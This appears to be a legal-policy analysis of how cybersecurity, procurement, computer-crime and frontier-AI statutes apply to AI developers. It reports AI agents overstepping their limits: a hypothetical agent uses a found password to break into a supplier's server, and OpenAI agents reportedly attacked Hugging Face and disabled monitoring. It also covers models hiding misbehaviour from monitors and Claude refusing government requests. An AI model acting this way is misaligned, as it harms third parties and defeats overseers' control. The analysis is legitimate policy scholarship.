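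### An agent breaks into a supplier's server

Suppose a lab is testing an agent's ability to write software, and the agent can't find a file it needs. On Monday it finds a password on a public website, uses the password to log in to a server at one of the lab's suppliers, and copies the file along with thousands of customer records. Nobody told it to do this. The lab's engineers notice on Tuesday. The supplier sees the strange login on Thursday and concludes at noon on Friday that it has had a serious breach.

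If this happened today, neither company would have to report it under CIRCIA. If the final rule were in force and matched the proposal, the supplier, if covered, would have to report to CISA by noon on the following Monday, a week after the break-in. A software firm with $10 million in annual revenue would usually be too small to be covered, unless it met one of the other criteria. If the supplier weren't covered, CISA might never hear about the incident.

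The lack of a human attacker would not excuse the supplier from reporting. The law defines an incident by what happened to a computer system without lawful authority, and the supplier hadn't agreed to let the lab test its defenses. If it had asked for such a test, the proposed rule would exempt the event.

The lab would probably have no duty to report, even though it knew first, because its agent broke into someone else's system and CIRCIA puts the duty on the victim. CIRCIA wouldn't require the lab to warn the supplier on Tuesday either, though their contract might. The answer would change if the agent had also seriously damaged the lab's own network, or if the supplier's server held the lab's private information and an outsider got in through the same hole.

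Other laws might require separate notices. State laws generally require a company to tell people when someone has stolen certain personal information about them. A publicly traded supplier would have four business days to disclose the breach to investors after deciding it was material. Federal contractors may soon have to report breaches involving sensitive government information within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). That requirement could apply to a lab, but only if the agent had reached such information.

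The supplier's report to CISA would describe the break-in fairly well. On CISA's new reporting form, released in November, the supplier would indicate whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. According to Mascellino, the form describes the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what attackers do. The supplier could record that someone logged in with a valid password and copied data, and might trace the connection to the lab.

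It could say very little about why the agent did this. The following facts would be in the lab's records, if anywhere:

- what task the engineers had given the agent
- whether the agent's written reasoning showed that it knew the login was unauthorized
- whether it tried to hide what it had done
- whether earlier tests had revealed similar behavior
- whether the lab's customers were already using the same model

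Without these facts, an official at CISA couldn't tell a misaligned agent from a criminal who had used the same model to steal data. The two cases would also need different fixes. The supplier can change its password in a few minutes, but if the agent learned during the lab's training to get files by any available means, the next agent may do the same to another company.

CISA could ask the lab for its records, and the lab could provide them voluntarily, as OpenAI and others might after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July. But CISA's subpoena power under CIRCIA applies to covered organizations that failed to file a required report, and this lab would not be one of them.

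### European and British law

The European Union's NIS2 Directive, in force since January 2023, sets security and reporting duties for organizations in 18 sectors. Member states had until October 17, 2024 to write it into national law. Most were late, so the duties have started at different times in different countries. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 member states, and in January 2026 it proposed amendments to simplify the directive.

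NIS2 has no category for AI developers, but it covers cloud computing and data center services, mainly from medium-sized and large companies. A firm that rents out data center space in Frankfurt for training models falls under it. A lab that trains models in its own data center may not, because the preamble excludes data centers that a company runs purely for its own purposes.

A lab that sells access to a hosted model may count as a cloud provider, since the directive defines cloud computing as remote access to a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources. The lab could object that its customers get answers from a model rather than control over computers. If the objection failed, the lab would have to secure its service and report serious incidents affecting it.

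NIS2 requires faster reporting than CIRCIA, with an early warning due within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. In the early warning, the organization must indicate whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, which would be awkward for the supplier in the example above to answer. The final report must give the likely threat or root cause. This requirement comes closer than the American proposal to covering why the agent broke in, but the supplier would still need the lab's help to explain it.

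The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products instead of organizations. It became law in December 2024 and applies in stages. Manufacturers must report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively using starting September 11, 2026. Most of the other duties start on December 11, 2027, when software and connected devices sold in the EU must have security built in and their makers must provide updates.

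This act can apply to an AI developer through its apps. A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally a service, which the act doesn't cover. But if the developer sells a phone app, the act also covers remote processing that the developer designed and the app needs to work, which arguably includes the model behind it. Open models that nobody supplies commercially are mostly exempt. The act doesn't regulate data centers as such. Its rules are about keeping attackers out of the product, so an agent that breaks into another company but leaves its own developer's app intact would not clearly trigger a report.

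Britain still relies on its Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, which cover essential services and some digital ones, including cloud computing. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to expand them, and the bill had its second reading in the House of Commons in January 2026. Many of the new duties need further regulations before they take effect.

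The bill would cover most data centers with a capacity of at least one megawatt. For data centers that serve only their owner, the threshold would be ten megawatts, so the bill, unlike NIS2, would cover a lab's large private data center. It would also cover companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and let regulators designate critical suppliers. A lab could be designated if essential services depended heavily enough on its model. As under NIS2, regulated organizations would have to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full one within 72.

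Ministers would also be able to direct regulated companies when a threat to the companies' systems endangers national security. They might use this power to make a data center cut off a customer whose AI agents were attacking its network. This power would be much harder to use against a developer whose model was dangerous but whose systems were secure.

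## Procurement bans, compulsory reporting and computer-crime law

The government can also stop buying from an AI developer, order it to hand over information, or prosecute it. These powers apply to developers more directly than infrastructure law does, but Congress created none of them with frontier models in mind.

### Two laws against sabotaged equipment

In 2010, Congress feared that the global electronics trade had left the military open to tampered equipment. A router maker, for example, could hide code in its routers that lets a foreign spy agency switch them off. The Pentagon can't easily detect such code, and an ordinary proceeding to bar a contractor could take too long. Congress therefore let the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems as a "supply chain risk". In 2018, it gave a similar power to the heads of federal agencies generally.

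| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (from 2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (from 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency may delay if the need is urgent |

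Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic in March 2026.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed offensive hacking operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets on their own. The Pentagon knew about these limits when it awarded Anthropic an agreement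 worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but would not let a supplier hold a veto over the military. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause, and Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

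On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with it. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment on the next business day, although Pentagon rules assign that job to the undersecretary for intelligence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

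### Two courts, opposite answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because the 2018 law sends all challenges to actions taken under it to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The company challenged the other measures before Judge Lin in California.

Lin blocked them in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and gone beyond the 2010 law. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. They had already told Lin that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop a defense contractor from using Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

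Lin reasoned that by "supply chain risk" Congress meant covert tampering, not a supplier openly refusing a contract term. She also found no technical basis for the Pentagon's fears. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but the company can't access or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then said its real worry was a sabotaged update. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it, and Lin noted that many other software suppliers could also try to hide something in an update.

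On September 25, the D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the 2018 law in a two-to-one decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

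Lin had read the same episodes differently. The only refusals she discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive asked about Claude's use in the overseas operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The courts also disagreed about free speech. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without losing government business, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). His argument is a good explanation of why the Pentagon ended the relationship, but a less convincing one of why it chose a label meant for saboteurs when it could simply have stopped buying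 Claude. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, did not reach the free speech question because she thought the 2018 law did not authorize the action.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, Anthropic is free of the designation under the 2010 law but still subject to the one under the 2018 law.

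### Whether a refusal is a supply chain risk

The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed even if no one meant harm. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The wording of the 2018 law somewhat supports this argument, because "any person" includes a friendly American company, and training a model to refuse a task could count as manipulating its design to "deny" a function.

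But the words around "manipulate" are about sabotage and malice, which suggests that Congress meant hostile acts. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's own statements point to different threats. The broad reading would also let the Pentagon call any major developer a supply chain risk, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The trade association CCIA, which backed Anthropic in court, warned of the resulting uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

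The argument about reliability also applies mainly to refusals that Anthropic trains into the model, whereas the two limits in dispute were contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude. If the Pentagon broke the terms, Anthropic could complain or sue, but the contract would not make the model stop working.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an agency can for now use the 2018 law against a supplier in a dispute over terms of use. The law is still a poor way to settle such a dispute. The Pentagon could already refuse to buy Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another supplier. The designation mainly let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of other defense contractors' work. That could be very expensive for Anthropic, which estimated that all the measures together would cost it billions of dollars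 in 2026. The company still didn't accept the clause.

A procurement ban reaches less far than the June export control, which took two models away from the public. An excluded developer can still train any model and sell it to everyone else. Within weeks of the designation, the government itself was discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos. Officials in this case also used a security power to make a developer drop safety limits, whereas most people who want AI regulation hope it will add them.

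### Reports under the Defense Production Act

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth also threatened that if Anthropic refused the clause, the Pentagon might declare the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that this was hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones and expand production of scarce goods. It isn't clear that Hegseth's plan would have worked. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may turn down a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic would presumably have argued that its usage limits were such terms.

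President Biden had used another part of the act to learn what AI developers were doing. Section 705 lets the president demand information needed to carry out the act, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey defense industries. In October 2023, Biden relied on the act to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". They had to describe:

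- their training of such models, including how they protected it from attackers
- who held the model weights and how they guarded them
- the results of safety tests, in which experts try to make a model do harmful things

The duty applied to models above the order's compute thresholds until the Commerce Department chose a better definition. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. A cluster with that capacity would need at least 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the main threshold of 10^26 operations, so the government could learn about the largest training runs before they finished.

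The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), did not define these models by hacking skill alone. Its general definition covers large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its three examples are helping people make biological or chemical weapons, powerful hacking, and the "evasion of human control or oversight" by deception. The order also defines safety testing to include looking for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", so developers would have had to report evidence of misalignment if they found it in testing.

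The Commerce Department began by sending companies a survey. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to notify it every quarter if they had passed a threshold or expected to within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

Some Republicans and business groups had objected that Congress wrote the act for wartime production, not for supervising a civilian technology. The objection has some force, because a survey of the companies that make submarine parts helps the Pentagon plan its purchases, while a standing duty to report safety tests looks more like regulation. BIS answered that the military would depend on AI models and needed to know whether they were reliable and secure. No court ruled on the question before the order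 was revoked.

Revoking the order did not repeal the act, so a president could demand the same reports again without a new AI law, as long as section 705 remains in force. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Trump did not use this power in the June order. Hegseth's threat shows that officials still see the act as a way to pressure a developer, although he wanted a product from Anthropic, not information. The SI Force cited no law in its October instruction to report rogue behavior, and section 705 would be an obvious choice if the administration wanted to make such reports compulsory.

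Even compulsory reporting doesn't keep a dangerous model off the market. Under the order, a developer above the threshold had to share its test results but could release the model whatever they showed. The order did require information about the model's behavior, which a break-in victim's report doesn't include.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Section 4 of Trump's June order makes AI-assisted hacking a priority for federal prosecutors, including cases where someone uses AI during a break-in to commit another crime. The Federal Register text names three existing laws, which cover identity fraud, wire fraud and unauthorized access to computers, and mentions people who use "AI agents" to get data unlawfully. The order creates no new crime, because a president can't, so it affects how prosecutors spend their time more than what they can prosecute.

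The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 governs unauthorized access. Its most widely used provision punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. Congress chose "intentionally" to protect people who enter someone else's system by mistake. Another provision covers reckless damage, but only if the person accessed the computer intentionally. Transmitting harmful code is a separate offense that requires intent to cause damage.

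These rules work well against a criminal who uses a model. If a gang tells an agent to break into a hospital's network and steal patient records, the gang intends the access, and it makes no difference that software carried it out. The model's developer would normally be safe from prosecution, because it didn't intend the attack and selling a tool that a customer misuses isn't enough to make the seller an accomplice.

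### An agent that nobody told to attack

The act is much harder to apply when no person chose the target. In the earlier example, a lab's agent finds a password online while working on a programming task and copies files from a supplier's server. The agent can't be a defendant, because the law punishes only people and organizations. A prosecutor therefore has to find a person who intended the access, and whether there is one depends on what the engineers knew and did.

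If an engineer told the agent to get into the server, intent is easy to prove. If the engineer told it to get the file "by any means", knowing that only the supplier had a copy, a jury might infer that the engineer wanted a break-in. But if the engineer only asked for a working program, nobody intended the access, so there is probably no crime under the act. This last scenario is the closest match to OpenAI's account of the July incident, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

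Suppose instead that the engineers noticed the break-in on Tuesday and let the agent keep copying files until Friday to see what it would do. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that they intended the access from Tuesday onward, particularly if they restarted the agent or gave it more time. But this would be a new kind of case, and the engineers would reply that they had only failed to stop the agent.

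A lab might also know from earlier tests that its agents sometimes break into outside systems, and run them anyway with weak safeguards. Most people would call this reckless, but the statute requires intentional access, and knowing that something might happen isn't the same as intending it. Courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it, but that requires more than carelessness, and a lab that studies its agents' misbehavior and publishes the results is doing nearly the opposite of avoiding the facts.

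Prosecutors can't easily solve the problem by charging the company instead. A company is criminally responsible for what its employees do and intend at work, but an AI agent isn't an employee. If no employee had the necessary intent, the company generally didn't either.

The victim could sue for damages under the same act, but would also have to show intentional access. The act also bars suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, which is close to what the victim would want to allege against the lab. A negligence suit under state law would be more promising, because the victim would need to show only that the lab failed to take reasonable care.

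### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided the problem of intent in a different way. On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July break-in, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). His office had begun investigating the company after the attack, and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given what it regards as OpenAI's poor security, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

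Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by promising safety and security while developing models that ignore instructions, cheat, hide their misbehavior from monitors and attack other companies. He also claims that OpenAI is a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or comfort. According to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

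For the nuisance claim, the state can argue that OpenAI knew its testing was dangerous and went ahead. It doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to hack Hugging Face. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2017, when it largely upheld a ruling against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous.

The comparison also shows where Bonta's case may be weak. Lead paint had harmed many children across the state, whereas the complaint centers on an attack on one company. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure and the public, but a judge will probably want evidence that such harm is likely, not just possible. The deception claim seems easier to prove if OpenAI promised specific safeguards that it knew it lacked. General statements that it takes safety seriously would be weaker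 evidence.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. Even if the first point is true, it is a weak defense, because a danger common to a whole industry can still be a nuisance. The new safeguards could matter more, because they affect whether a court still needs to order changes.

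Pennsylvania is also seeking answers from OpenAI about the July attack. Its attorney general's office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that he had joined a group making that demand. The group contends that the company failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly.

Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. In October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. If OpenAI had investigated less or kept its findings private, Bonta would have had less to cite. Congress tried to avoid this problem in CIRCIA by restricting how agencies can use a company's incident reports against it, but the restriction doesn't cover findings a developer chooses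 to publish.

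## AI statutes in force and proposed, and whether security law is the main route

California's suit against OpenAI reportedly alleges deception and public nuisance, although the state has had a law for frontier models since January 1, 2026. Evidently, a government can have a dedicated AI statute and still use other laws first. Whether governments use security powers more than AI statutes is a separate question, and answering it requires a standard for what counts as use.

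A good standard for judging an instrument is whether it has changed what a developer released, when, or to whom. The June export control and the request that delayed GPT-5.6 both meet this standard.

This standard favors abrupt measures. A shutdown makes the news, but outsiders may never learn that a statute led a developer to spend an extra week testing a model. Counting the developers with enforceable duties would favor statutes instead. Still, the argument over a "main route" is about who intervenes between a developer and its customers, so the effect on releases matters most.

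### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January, as Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) said it would. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Developers do not have to report on a model trained with less computing power, however capable it is.

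The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
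- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The last of these is loss of control, and it needs no attacker. The hacking test in Executive Order 14409 has no equivalent.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and must follow it. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

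SB 53 doesn't let officials stop a release, but it requires a company to follow its own framework, so a promise not to release a certain kind of model without safeguards becomes enforceable. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use this requirement in February 2026. According to Fortune, it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misalignment that the company's framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the framework required those protections only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and said this model could not.

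The dispute exposes a weakness of the law, which lets a company write the rule it must obey. A cautious legal department might prefer a vague framework because it is harder to violate than a precise one. The accusation didn't take the model off the market, and there is no sign that California has yet fined anyone under SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the law's implementation as unfinished, with remaining choices that will affect other governments.

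The definition of an incident is also narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as an injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the break-in, unless the agents had also deceived the company in the way the law describes.

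New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it could not legally bind any release in 2026. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Both laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and cover the same broad kinds of catastrophic risk, including loss of control.

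New York's law will be stricter in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law, which also focuses on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

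### The European Union's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act began as a law about particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers "scrambled" to add rules for generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Those rules have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers of models on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

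The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission can add other models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it is based.

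Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. It includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it has no minimum number of deaths. Developers must test their models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. It names four risks that every signer must assess: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signers promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety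 and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance in another way.

A developer can launch a model without the AI Office's approval, but the Commission can afterward demand documents, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million in California.

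The Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to fine or recall a model in the first four months. Data protection law has a stronger record of restricting releases in Europe. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks. This resembles the June shutdown in Washington, except that the Italian regulator published its order and the conditions for lifting it.

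Security law has a smaller role in the EU partly because each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A national export authority can tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export, much as BIS can, but most developers of frontier models are not in Europe. The Commission has no equivalent of the Commerce Department's letter, so a statute was the natural way for it to gain authority over American companies.

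### China's registration system, and Britain without a statute

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on January 1, 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, computing infrastructure and training data, to improving ethical rules, and to strengthening risk monitoring. The article is mostly a statement of policy and gives developers no detailed duties.

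The rules that affect releases are older. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service can influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Baidu had limited its Ernie Bot to invited users for months, and opened it to everyone on August 31, 2023, after regulators approved it and several rivals. The requirement clearly meets the standard of changing when a developer released a model and to whom.

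These measures are harder to classify. They deal specifically with AI, but they were issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies rather than the legislature, and they rest on existing laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. China has no comprehensive AI statute. Its system is therefore an unusually direct example of AI regulation through security law, although much of its purpose is political. Services must uphold "core socialist values", and the assessment focuses more on a model's output than on whether the model might escape its developer's control. The measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

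On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The Commerce Department's June letter was legally doubtful because it raised the question of whether such remote access is an export, and China's draft would not treat it as one.

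The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. The controls could therefore slow some foreign deals even before the list is final, but they have little to do with what Chinese users get.

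The United Kingdom has no dedicated statute for frontier models. The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but has not passed them. Its AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models under voluntary agreements and can't block a release. The cybersecurity bill before Parliament would regulate data centers and some suppliers, but wouldn't set the missing rules for frontier models.

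### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

Mythos Preview helped to produce a leading AI bill in Congress as well as the June order. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the model's hacking ability had motivated her. Concern about cybersecurity can therefore lead to a dedicated AI statute, so security law and AI-specific law aren't simply rival routes to regulation.

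Their first draft became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July with four other House members, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill went to two committees. Committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version. That version used the 10^26 threshold and placed more duties on developers that spent more on AI. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to continuously assess their safety work. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license these organizations.

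The bill's definition of catastrophic risk follows California's fairly closely and includes a model evading control. Its definition of an incident is wider. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, three of the bill's four types of incident require no harm, and developers would have 72 hours to report one. An agent that escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's systems would probably count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

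The standard for an acceptable model is more debatable. A developer would have to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweighed it. Almost every developer expects enormous benefits from its models, so a verifier who accepted those forecasts could justify a great deal of risk.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

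If this had been the law in June, Anthropic would have received the reasons for the control on Fable 5 and the conditions for lifting it. The company would also have had a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The government would have struggled to meet the threshold if, as Anthropic said, the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor flaws. But an order could have applied to both Americans and foreigners, so officials wouldn't have needed to argue that using a model is an export.

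One clause would have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would have closed part of the security route, but officials could easily have avoided the clause by giving a different reason. The June letter, for example, cited the risk of foreign military intelligence use, which is a different legal ground.

The July version of the bill barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and was aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described the goal as a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork. The clause made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in,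 Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The change pleased many Democrats but may have lost the bill its Republican partner.

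### Other bills before Congress

Two more proposals came out around the start of December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a draft of the text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Because Maloy is a Republican, the SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act.

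In negotiations over a Senate AI bill, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, takes these terms from a Reuters report that relied on aides and others close to the talks. By mid-September, the senators had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

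| Proposal | Who would test models | When the government could stop one | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organizations | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | July text overrode them; revised text keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | If the commerce secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stronger ones |
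| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Before release, by withholding approval | Keeps stronger ones |
| Senate draft (as reported) | Undecided | If it judges certain advanced models unsafe, subject to court challenge | Overrides them |

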